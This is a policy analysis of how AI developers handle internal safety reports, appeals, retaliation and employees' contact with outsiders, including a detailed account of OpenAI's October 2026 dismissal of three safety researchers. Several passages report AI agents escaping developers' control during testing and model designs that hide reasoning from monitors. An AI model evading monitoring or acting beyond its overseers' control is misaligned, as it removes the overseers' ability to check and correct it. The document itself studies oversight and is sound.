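OpenAI promises to explain the outcome of a misconduct case as transparently as privacy and its legal obligations allow. When someone raises a safety concern anonymously, Compliance tells them when the review has ended, but the policy includes no promise to explain why their concern was rejected.

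Terracol expects much more from the reply, which should list the allegations the organisation investigated and explain why it left any out. For each allegation investigated, it should give a conclusion (substantiated, not substantiated or inconclusive) and outline any corrective measures. It should also mention any important limits on the investigation, such as a witness who refused to talk.

Some of this has to remain private. The engineer doesn't need to know whether her colleague received a warning, but the company can tell her, without intruding on anyone's privacy, whether it will repeat the test. If trade secrets prevent a full answer, the company should tell her so and give the full answer to someone who is allowed to read it and had no part in the decision.

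Terracol also wants the reporting person to see the findings and comment on them before they become final. She may notice that the investigator looked up the wrong test run. This step delays the process and increases the risk of a leak, so before a launch the company might give her two hours and show her only the technical conclusion.

The accused should also receive written findings. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed told the Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation of which sensitive information they had supposedly mishandled. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company replied that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy justifies withholding the findings from the public, but not from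 the people they concern.

### Appeals

An employee should be able to appeal a decision if the reviewer misread a log, for example, or had an undisclosed part in the launch. Refusing appeals lets a company close cases quickly and stops a determined employee from arguing for months, and some employees will honestly disagree with the outcome whatever the company does, but they still need a way to challenge errors and conflicts of interest.

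Terracol would let either the reporting person or the accused appeal over the fairness and quality of the process, and would reopen a closed case when material new evidence arrives. For an AI developer, four grounds for appeal would probably be enough: the reviewer had a conflict of interest, ignored evidence, answered the wrong question or missed the deadline. Someone who took no part in the first review should hear the appeal. An employee who only weighs the same evidence differently would not get a second hearing, but the company should keep her dissent on file.

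A missed deadline should count as a refusal. Otherwise a company could prevent an appeal by never finishing the review. An appeal is still worthwhile after a launch because the company can restrict the model, add safeguards or withdraw it.

### The line to the board

Executives can summarize reports for the board, or employees can write to the directors themselves. Anthropic commits to quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including those it doesn't substantiate. It also promises to notify the board promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations of misconduct and may escalate safety concerns to the Safety and Security Committee.

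Anthropic's promise is stronger because it leaves executives less discretion over which reports reach the board. But the word "substantiated" weakens it, because if an executive wrongly rejects a report about an urgent danger, the directors may not learn of it until the next quarterly update.

A direct line matters most when the report concerns the chief executive or someone close to him. Compliance staff and the RSO would be investigating a person who may control their careers, whereas independent directors can overrule the chief executive or replace him. These directors are part-time and may know little about testing models for weapons risk, and managers may resent employees who go over their heads. But the directors can still do the limited job of choosing a reviewer with no conflict of interest and making sure that the review happens. Terracol recommends that the officer in charge of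 reports answer to both the board and the head of the organisation, so that neither depends entirely on the other for information.

After OpenAI dismissed the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote an open letter to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they explained that they chose these bodies for their role in overseeing safety at the company. The letter isn't evidence that the researchers had tried to reach the committee privately and failed. But an employee who follows OpenAI's written procedure has to rely on Compliance to pass her concern on, and a private address for the committee's independent members would cost almost nothing.

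### One report as a calendar

Suppose an engineer reports anonymously on Monday, March 1, 2027, that her company has used its newest model internally for six weeks without the monitoring promised in its safety framework. The head of research approved this. The table gives the latest dates under each set of rules, assuming the rules apply to her report and the company uses all the time allowed.

| Rules | Acknowledgement | First news of progress | Final answer | Board learns of it |
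|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as misconduct | March 3 (a target) | March 31, unless there are extenuating circumstances | When resolved; no date | Audit Committee, at the company's discretion |
| OpenAI, as a safety concern | No date | No date | When the review ends; no date | Safety Committee, at the company's discretion |
| Anthropic's RSP | No date | No date | "Promptly" investigates; no promise of a reply | By June 30; promptly if substantiated and a material safety risk |
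| California's SB 53 | No date | About April 1, then monthly | No date | By June 30 |
| EU Directive | March 8 | June 8 | No date | No rule |
| Terracol's principles | A short, strict deadline, with no number | June 1, or sooner if the initial assessment ends; then at least every three months | Findings required; no date | Regular reports; no date |

The board dates look late because a duty to update directors quarterly can leave a long gap between updates. If the directors received their first-quarter update in February, the company could wait until the end of June to give them the next one. By then, the model would have run without the promised monitoring for more than five months.

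How a report is classified matters more at OpenAI than anywhere else in the table. If Compliance classifies the missing monitoring as an intentional breach of policy, the engineer hears back by March 31, but if Compliance classifies it as a safety concern, there is no set date for a reply.

None of the six sets of rules fixes a date for the final answer. A complicated fraud case may justify leaving the date open, but the central question in this example is whether the monitoring is on, which someone can check on the first day. The US nuclear regulator's new target of at most 21 business days (March 30 in this example) is a reasonable starting point for an AI developer.

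A company could set a calendar like this one:

- **March 2:** A qualified person reads the report, checks whether the monitoring is on and preserves the logs. Because the report concerns a senior executive, an independent director receives it the same day.
- **March 3:** The director confirms that the person running the case doesn't answer to the head of research, and the engineer receives the terms of reference.
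- **March 12:** A specialist with no part in the decision gives a signed opinion on the danger. If it is serious, the company restores the monitoring or restricts the model while the investigation continues.
- **March 30:** The engineer receives a written answer with reasons. If the company needs longer, she receives the reason for the delay and a new date.
- **April 13:** Her time to appeal runs out, unless she finds new evidence.
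- **April 30:** Someone who took no part in the first review decides any appeal.

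## Making retaliation difficult to carry out

Suppose that on March 30 an engineer receives a full written answer to her report. Two weeks later, her manager takes her off the team that tests new models. Company policy forbids retaliation, so she can complain, but she has to prove why he moved her, which he knows better than anyone.

A ban on retaliation helps an employee only after she has been harmed, but other arrangements work earlier. A manager's motives matter much less if he never learns who wrote the report, or can't transfer her until someone outside his department approves. In guidance to the companies it licenses, the US nuclear regulator similarly noted that employees' willingness to raise safety concerns can depend on whether senior management can detect and prevent retaliation (NRC, 2005).

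### What the companies count as retaliation

OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action taken against someone for using her rights under the policy, or to discourage her or others from raising concerns. Its ban on retaliation also protects people who help a colleague report, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct.

Some exclusion for "honest feedback or performance management" is necessary, because a manager must be able to tell an employee who has made a report that her code is full of bugs. But a manager who wants to punish her will probably do it through performance management, and it isn't clear whether "honest" applies to that as well as to "feedback". By contrast, the EU Whistleblowing Directive's chapter on *Protection Measures* (2020) lists a negative performance assessment as a form of retaliation, along with a transfer of duties, withheld training, blacklisting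 and a psychiatric referral. OpenAI could keep its exclusion and add one sentence: "Feedback or performance management is retaliation if you receive it because you raised a concern."

A manager may also punish the wrong person. An employee wrongly suspected of writing an anonymous report has not used any rights under the policy, and would have to argue that the manager meant to discourage others from reporting. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, as amended by the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), forbids retaliation against anyone the employer believes has disclosed a violation or may disclose one. A company policy should include the same rule.

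Anthropic's published ban covers a narrower subject because it is part of the company's policy on RSP breaches. However, both companies accepted the same list of forbidden acts when they signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, signatories promise not to use termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations or a hostile work environment against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. A company that has already accepted this list for external reports would find it hard to justify weaker protection for internal ones.

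The two companies also differ in where they send someone who suspects retaliation. OpenAI treats retaliation as misconduct, so she can report it to Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line, and OpenAI's targets for acknowledging reports and giving updates apply. Anthropic tells her to go to her manager or her People Partner, who is her team's human resources adviser. The manager is the person most likely to have retaliated, and the People Partner probably advises him on staffing and may have helped plan the action she is reporting. Anthropic should let her go to whoever handled her original report, because that person already knows what she said and when.

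### How often retaliation happens

Survey estimates of the retaliation rate vary widely. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, reported in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), about a third of those who thought that others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. In the private sector, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's Global Business Ethics Survey (2021) found that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% three years earlier. The actual rate probably didn't nearly double in that time. Both surveys measure what employees perceived, and someone who gets a poor review after making a report may not know why.

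Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied more serious cases, alleged frauds at large American companies, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employee whistleblowers who were named, 82% said that they had been forced out, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. These disputes became public, so they are probably worse than average, but they show that retaliation can mean a change of duties as well as a dismissal.

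Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of AI developers. A researcher at one of these companies depends on access to computing power, unreleased models and the meetings where people decide what to test. A manager could damage her career by withdrawing any of these without cutting her salary, and a survey limited to dismissals and demotions would not record it.

AIWI takes from Kohn and colleagues the figure that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of federal retaliation cases. This figure can't show whether reporting to an employer is riskier than going straight to a regulator. If 950 people report a concern to their employer and 50 go straight to a regulator, and employers retaliate against 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, there will be 95 victims in the first group and 10 in the second. If every victim brings a case, internal reporters will bring over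 90% of the cases even though their risk was half as high.

Reporting internally could also be riskier than going to a regulator, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential tip it doesn't know about. To compare the two routes, a researcher would need to know how many people used each one and how many of them faced retaliation, including those who never sued, but court records don't contain either number.

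### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign the agreement and expected to give up equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

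Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, including the power to exclude them from the sales where holders could cash it out. OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, so an excluded former employee could keep all her vested equity and still be unable to sell it.

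Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms. AIWI notes an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. People who negotiate such agreements are often senior, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

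On July 1, whistleblowers from OpenAI wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid companies to impede people from contacting it about possible violations of securities law. A letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024) quotes their four allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
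- employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations;
- employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The last of these would remove the money that might compensate a whistleblower for a ruined career. These were allegations, and the whistleblowers asked the SEC to act on them even if OpenAI was already changing its contracts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that one of them told the Washington Post the contracts signalled that the company didn't want employees talking to regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

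OpenAI told a group of senators on July 31 that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. It had informed the employees in May, then sent another message and updated its documents in July. It also pointed to its employee handbook, which prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to government agencies. In an August 8 letter, Senator Warren's office asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employee's agreements conflicted.

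That question matters more than whether OpenAI ever took anyone's equity. The threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out, and an employee with millions of dollars at stake would be unwise to rely on a handbook that contradicted her contract. The reversal did not remove every risk. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, credited the company for it but said that staff might still fear being fired or sued for damages, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

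### Putting the promise in the contract

An employer can usually change a policy whenever it likes, but a signed agreement binds both sides. If the two conflict, a court will probably begin with the agreement. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's current policy that makes its promises on retaliation enforceable beyond what statutes already require. It also found nothing telling employees that those promises may be voluntary.

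The law already voids or forbids some contract terms. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. The EU Directive goes further: no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the rights it grants, and this includes advance agreements to settle disputes by private arbitration. People covered by neither law depend on the company's own contracts and policies.

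A company that means its promise could put these terms into every employment, contractor, equity and separation agreement:

1. "We will not retaliate against you for raising a concern under our reporting policy, and you may enforce this promise in court."
2. "If another agreement or policy conflicts with this promise, this promise applies."
3. "We will not cancel your vested equity, delay it or exclude you from a sale because you raised a concern."
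4. "We will not weaken these terms for a concern you have already raised."

A promise to follow a procedure is easier to enforce than a promise not to retaliate. If the contract states that the company won't dismiss an employee within a year of her report without a reviewer's signature, a judge only has to check whether the signature exists. The company's lawyers will object that both promises invite lawsuits. They have a point about the promise not to retaliate, because a dispute over motives is expensive for both sides.

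### Who has to prove what

A person who sues ordinarily has to prove her case. This is hard in a retaliation dispute because the employer holds the emails and performance records and knows why it acted. Both SB 53 and the EU Directive move part of the burden of proof to the employer.

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, sets out two steps for deciding a retaliation claim. The employee must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never reported. That is a much higher standard, and a plausible explanation is not enough to meet it.

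Under the Directive, the employee only has to show that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that one caused the other, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The employee's burden is lighter than in California. The employer's may be lighter too, because the Directive doesn't require clear and convincing evidence. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* argues that the phrase "duly justified grounds" encourages employers to look for sham reasons. It recommends that national laws follow the Directive's preamble, which requires an employer to show that its action was not linked to the report in any way. The difference matters because most employees have done something in the past year that could justify a reprimand.

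Section 98.6 of California's Labor Code creates a rebuttable presumption in favour of an employee's retaliation claim if her employer acts against her within 90 days of her protected activity. Crowell & Moring's *Amendments to California’s Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees* explains that she would otherwise have to establish a causal link herself. The section covers reports under the chapter that includes section 1102.5, but it doesn't name the separate chapter that SB 53 created. The presumption is therefore available to an employee who reports that her company broke the law, but apparently not to one who reports a catastrophic danger that is lawful.

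Shifting the burden of proof also helps only people whose reports the law protects. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53 expects whistleblowers to show a foreseeable and material risk, not just a good-faith concern. This slightly overstates the problem. The statute requires reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

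Lawsuits are slow, so both laws allow temporary relief. Under SB 53, a court can order a company to halt or undo alleged retaliation while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The court must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. This power is valuable, but the employee still has to hire a lawyer and sue her employer, probably within days of losing her job.

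### Arrangements that work before the harm

The simplest protection is to keep the reporting person's name from anyone who could punish her. OpenAI shares names on a strict need-to-know basis, but its promise to ask for consent before disclosing a reporting person's identity appears only in the appendix for EU countries. It could extend that promise to everyone who reports. The investigator should also keep a dated list of the people who have learned the name, and the manager whose decision is in question should not be on it. If someone on the list later tries to dismiss her, the list shows that he knew she had made the report.

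Secrecy often fails because the employee has already raised the problem with her manager or because he can guess who made the report. The company then has to limit what he can do. For a year after the report, another manager could decide her rating, bonus and new equity, after asking her usual manager for written facts about her work. The other manager will know her work less well, but her usual manager can still supply facts, such as that a project was late, without choosing her bonus. The same rule should cover decisions about her projects and her access to computing power and models.

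These protections can reveal who has made a report. If the software requires a manager to get special permission to move one member of his team, he knows that she has reported something. The company can avoid this by sending every proposed dismissal, demotion and involuntary transfer to the same office. A reviewer there checks the employee's name against a confidential list of people who have made reports, and examines the proposal more closely only if the name is on it. Someone who reported anonymously won't be on the list, but she could identify herself to the reviewer alone if she came under threat.

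#### Independent approval

Slovak law requires prior approval. A 2014 law protected whistleblowers through the labour inspectorates, which were overburdened, according to Transparency International Slovakia's *Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Framework National Compliance Analysis* (2026). A 2019 reform provided for a separate Whistleblower Protection Office, which began work in March 2021.

Once an employer in Slovakia learns that an employee has protected status, it generally needs consent from the country's Whistleblower Protection Office to dismiss her or take any other employment action that she disagrees with, as CMS's *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in Slovakia* explains. The employer has to apply for consent, name the action and justify it, according to the office's *Protected whistleblower at the workplace*. The law firm Bird & Bird describes any such action without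 consent as ineffective. According to the office's *Summary information for the whistleblower*, an employee can also ask the office to suspend a measure that her employer has already taken.

Slovakia's system makes the employer explain itself first, while the employee still has her job. It shows that a country can run such a system, but not that doing so has reduced retaliation. Slovakia gives the decision to a public body, which a company can't do on its own. Some American nuclear operators have a voluntary version, an executive review board that checks proposed discipline for signs of retaliation before the discipline takes effect. But the board's members are usually the company's own managers and lawyers, who may be reluctant to overrule a colleague.

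An AI developer could appoint an outside employment arbitrator or an independent director with no part in the disputed decision. The approval rule could work as follows:

1. The manager submits the proposed action, his reasons and the evidence for them.
2. The reviewer checks when he first raised the problem, and how he treated other people with similar records.
3. The employee sees the reasons and has two working days to reply.
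4. The reviewer decides within five working days whether the company would have taken the same action without the report.
5. If the reviewer refuses, the action has no effect.

The company would need an exception for emergencies. If it has evidence that an employee is copying model weights, it must be able to cut off her access within minutes. It should keep paying her and let her equity vest until the reviewer decides.

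The period should last at least a year. A manager who knew that protection ended after 90 days could wait until day 91, and a shorter period might also miss annual reviews and pay decisions. Only a report through a designated channel should start the period. A company can forbid retaliation for every doubt posted in Slack, but if each one also triggered the approval rule, nearly every safety researcher would be under it permanently.

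#### Reasons, follow-up and remedies

Requiring managers to give written reasons for acting against an employee is useful even where nobody has to approve those reasons. A manager who has signed and dated an explanation can't easily replace it with a better one once a lawyer is involved. The employee should also get a copy. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they never received one.

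The company also has to look for retaliation that needs no formal decision, such as leaving someone out of meetings. OpenAI may contact a reporting person 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation. AIWI welcomed this step, but the policy makes it optional and limits it to certain types of concern, such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. The separate process for safety concerns includes no such check. The check also comes late. If an investigation takes four months, the company first contacts her about five months after the report, when she may already have lost her project.

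It would be better to schedule checks for retaliation from the date of the report, after one month, three months, six months and the next pay review. Whoever makes the check should look at the whistleblower's performance rating, pay, projects and access as well as asking how she is. She may not know that her bonus fell by more than her colleagues' did, or may be afraid to complain about it.

If a company retaliates anyway, the remedy has to match what the employee lost. Section 98.6 entitles her to reinstatement and lost wages and benefits, and the employer may owe her a penalty of up to $10,000. Suppose she had $2.4 million in equity due to vest evenly over the next two years, or $100,000 a month. The maximum penalty equals about three days of vesting. Her lawyer could argue that the equity counts as a lost benefit, but a company could avoid that dispute by promising in advance to restore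 her equity as if she had never left. It should also correct her performance record and pay her legal costs if she wins.

A manager who retaliates should face consequences, as should the company. If only the company is penalized, he may benefit from removing a critic without risking anything himself. The NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* notes that the nuclear regulator can act against the individual responsible. OpenAI's policy makes retaliation punishable by discipline, up to dismissal. A senior manager will find that threat credible only if someone other than his friends on the executive team decides whether he retaliated.

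### A reassignment two weeks after a report

On May 3, 2027, a researcher in California reports to the head of safety that her company skipped a cyberattack test that its published framework requires. Assessing such risks is her job, so SB 53 covers her. On May 17, her manager, who knows about the report, moves her to a team that cleans training data. Her pay stays the same, but she loses access to unreleased models. He says the data team was short-staffed.

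The result depends on what is in the records and which rules apply. The EU column below covers the case where she works in a member state and her report concerns a breach of EU law.

| What the records show | At-will rules alone | SB 53 | EU Directive | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email from April 20 chose her for the move | The move stands | The company probably wins | The company probably wins | Approved |
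| An email from April 20 asked for one more person but named nobody | The move stands | She probably wins if the court thinks the report contributed | Uncertain | Refused until he explains why he chose her |
| The same email, and a message from May 6 in which he wrote that he wanted her away from the launch because of her report | The move stands | She wins | She wins | Refused |

At-will rules alone do not protect her, even in the situation in the third row. An employer that may dismiss someone for a bad reason may also transfer her for one, and it could win the case even if the manager admitted his motive.

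The case in the second row is the hardest and probably the most common. Under SB 53, the company might first argue that a transfer at the same pay did her no harm. She could answer that a safety researcher without access to new models can't do the work her career depends on. She then has to show that the report contributed to the transfer. The two-week gap suggests that it did, and because skipping a framework test breaks California law, she could also sue under section 1102.5 and use the 90-day presumption there. If the court accepts the link, the April email won't be a sufficient defense, because it proves only that the data team needed somebody, not that the manager would have picked her.

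In the EU, an employee who is transferred to other duties after making a report does not have to prove that the report caused the transfer. The Whistleblower Directive lists a transfer of duties as a form of retaliation, and the court presumes the cause. But a judge might accept a staff shortage as a justified ground for the move. On the stricter reading that the Whistleblowing International Network prefers, the company would also have to show that the report played no part in choosing her, and it would probably lose.

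Winning in court may not help much with the skipped test, because without a temporary order the researcher could spend a year cleaning data while the company launched the model without its best-informed critic. Under prior approval, a reviewer asks almost the same question as the court, but before May 17. The manager has to explain within days why he chose the one person who had just reported a problem with his launch. If two colleagues have more experience with training data, he will struggle to justify that choice. If one of them volunteers, the data team gets its extra person and the researcher keeps working on safety.

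### The employee who reports to save her job

Employers will object that an employee who expects to be dismissed could file a report to gain a year of protection. This will happen occasionally. Her manager may also have softened his criticism in writing and been frank only in conversation. His first honest record of her poor work will then date from after the report and look like an excuse for dismissing her, even though it's true.

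Prior approval delays a justified dismissal but doesn't forbid it. If the manager recorded the problem before the report, the reviewer can approve the dismissal within a week. If he didn't, he can set written goals for the employee, have another manager judge the results and apply again in two or three months. The company pays her salary for longer than it wanted to, but the cost is modest for an employer that may pay researchers millions. Similarly, under SB 53, even a court's temporary order can't stop a developer from disciplining or dismissing someone for conduct unrelated to her claim. EU countries must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

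The reviewer should also have few cases to decide. NAVEX's data suggest that a company with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year. About 22 of those would name the reporter. If one in ten of those reporters faced dismissal, demotion or an unwanted transfer in the following year, the reviewer would have about two cases. A good channel might attract five times as many reports, but the reviewer would still have fewer than one case a month.

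An employee could file a new report every eleven months to renew her protection. The reviewer should be able to treat a repeated concern as part of the original report, so that only a new problem starts another year of protection. Someone who keeps finding real problems would still be protected for as long as she works there, which the company should be able to accept.

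## Setting rules for talking to people outside the company

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a dismissal must know which rules the employee should have followed. Those rules are hardest to establish when a company accuses a safety researcher of telling an outsider too much, because talking to outsiders is often part of the researcher's job.

A developer has good reasons for secrecy, since a competitor that learns how a new model works can copy it, and a description of the company's weak points could help someone steal it. But safety staff need outside evaluators to check their work, and those evaluators sometimes need the same secret information. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over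 what evaluators may publish. Employees may also have a legal right to give the authorities information their contracts require them to keep secret.

A ban on sharing anything confidential without permission is the easiest rule to write, but researchers who work with outside evaluators every day would soon break it, usually with their managers' knowledge. The company could then choose which of them to punish.

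### What each outsider may hear

An employee's freedom to talk depends heavily on who is listening. The table covers employees in California and the EU.

| Recipient | What the law allows | What the companies' own rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and prosecutors | SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority; EU workers may go straight to the competent authority | OpenAI exempts legally protected disclosures from its confidentiality agreements; both companies have promised not to punish people who give the authorities information about systemic risks |
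| Legislators | California protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry, but an unprompted tip is less clearly safe | OpenAI's handbook allowed reports to government agencies in 2024, which may not include legislators |
| Her own lawyer | Federal law lets her share trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected violation of law | OpenAI's exemption for protected disclosures should apply |
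| Embedded assessors | No statute clearly protects her | Anthropic tells staff to share most information with METR; OpenAI restricts which staff its assessors may talk to |
| Independent experts | No statute clearly protects her | She normally needs the company's permission to share anything confidential |
| Journalists | US law rarely protects her; EU law does if official reports have failed or the danger is imminent | Both companies have dropped their standard non-disparagement terms, but confidentiality still applies |

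The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields an employee from trade secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could therefore show her lawyer records showing that the company skipped a safety test it had promised in its framework. The Act helps her less if she thinks a design is dangerous but lawful, and it doesn't stop her employer from firing her.

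A company policy should state that employees may contact an authority or their own lawyer without asking or telling anyone at the company. A consent requirement, like the one whistleblowers alleged was in OpenAI's old agreements, would let the company block a report, and even a request to tell the legal department first would expose an employee before she had reported anything. The policy should also name legislators as authorities, since employees shouldn't have to work out whether a senator counts as a government agency.

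Employees can share opinions with journalists more freely than evidence. An employee may tell a reporter that she thinks a launch is reckless, although an at-will employer may still be able to fire her for it. If she backs up her opinion with unpublished test results, she has probably also broken her confidentiality agreement.

The rules are vaguest for independent experts, such as an academic who designed a test the company uses. Safety researchers consult such people regularly. No authority has appointed these experts, and often no contract binds them to secrecy, so what employees may tell them depends on what the company permits and whether anyone wrote that permission down.

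### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang co-led the program that produces safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

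The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs that could make models harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check this text for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned more but wrote down less of its reasoning might be more capable and harder to oversee. The design of such a model is also one of a developer's most valuable secrets.

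The Wall Street Journal reconstructed most of the following sequence from interviews with both sides:

- **Summer:** Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
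- **August:** Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it. Meanwhile, METR hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
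- **September 1:** The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.
- **About September 24:** OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It saw that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear.
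- **October 1:** OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. The date comes from Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which places the dismissals two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord that committed it to outside evaluation.
- **October 8:** The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.
- **October 9:** OpenAI replied on the social network X.

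Both sides agree that Korbak used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved for this purpose, and that Wang still had access to an executive's email. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Both sides also say they want outside assessors at the company and models that people can monitor.

They disagree about almost everything else that matters to the dismissals:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
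|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | They violated clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time, while the company was still writing rules for the investigation |
| Did they share secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information, which the company has not described publicly | They never gave confidential information to outsiders and were not The Information's source |
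| Was contact with evaluators the reason? | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group | OpenAI told Korbak and Balesni that it was about their contact with outsiders |
| Why did OpenAI fire Wang? | It has given only the general reason that applies to all three | The company told her it was for repeatedly accessing the executive's email |
| Was it punishment for speaking out? | No, and it has never fired anyone for raising concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext |
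| Did they get reasons? | It conducted a thorough investigation and keeps employment matters private | They heard reasons only in conversation and never received them in writing |

OpenAI's statement, which Financial Express printed in full, described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". If so, the letter answers only some of the charges, and outsiders cannot assess the rest. The researchers, Korbak and colleagues, had heard a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, but they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

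Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's email when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. Her phone showed both inboxes together, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the access, or it may have had a different reason. It could have explained its reason to her in one written sentence.

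The two accounts of the rules may be compatible. OpenAI could have had a clear general policy on sensitive information but no settled rule on how its contact person should talk to outside investigators during an emergency. Korbak could then have broken that policy while doing what his colleagues expected of him. Greenblatt's position complicated matters further, since he was an independent expert when he wrote his proposal and part of an authorised investigation when he read OpenAI's logs. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

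OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking. Two unexplained cases can't establish a pattern of retaliation, and companies do sometimes fire people for real leaks. But employees who learn about each case only through the press can't tell what to avoid.

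No court, regulator or independent reviewer appears to have published a finding on the October dismissals, and the researchers do not appear to have sued. On November 16, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the testing failures behind the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. The Attorney General had subpoenaed the company on September 30, the day before the dismissals, but OpenAI had already inspected the phones, so the timing is weak evidence that the subpoena and the dismissals are connected.

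The lawsuit shows why rules on outside contact matter. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is correct, some employees knew about more than 50 incidents that the public didn't. Those employees needed to know whether they could discuss the incidents with METR, and whether they could tell the Attorney General without asking anyone.

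### Written rules that might have settled the dispute

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says its policies were already clear. A short document that both sides had seen before the investigation began would have settled at least that part of the dispute.

#### Categories of information

A company could sort its information by how much harm a disclosure would do, and state who may receive each kind:

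| Information | Embedded assessor | Independent expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and the public safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evidence, such as test results, incident logs and missed commitments | Yes | With written approval |
| Unreleased designs, training methods and security weaknesses | With written approval for a named person | Only a general description, with written approval |
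| Copies of model weights, customer data and privileged legal advice | No | No |

A sentence above the table should say that none of these limits applies to disclosures that the law protects.

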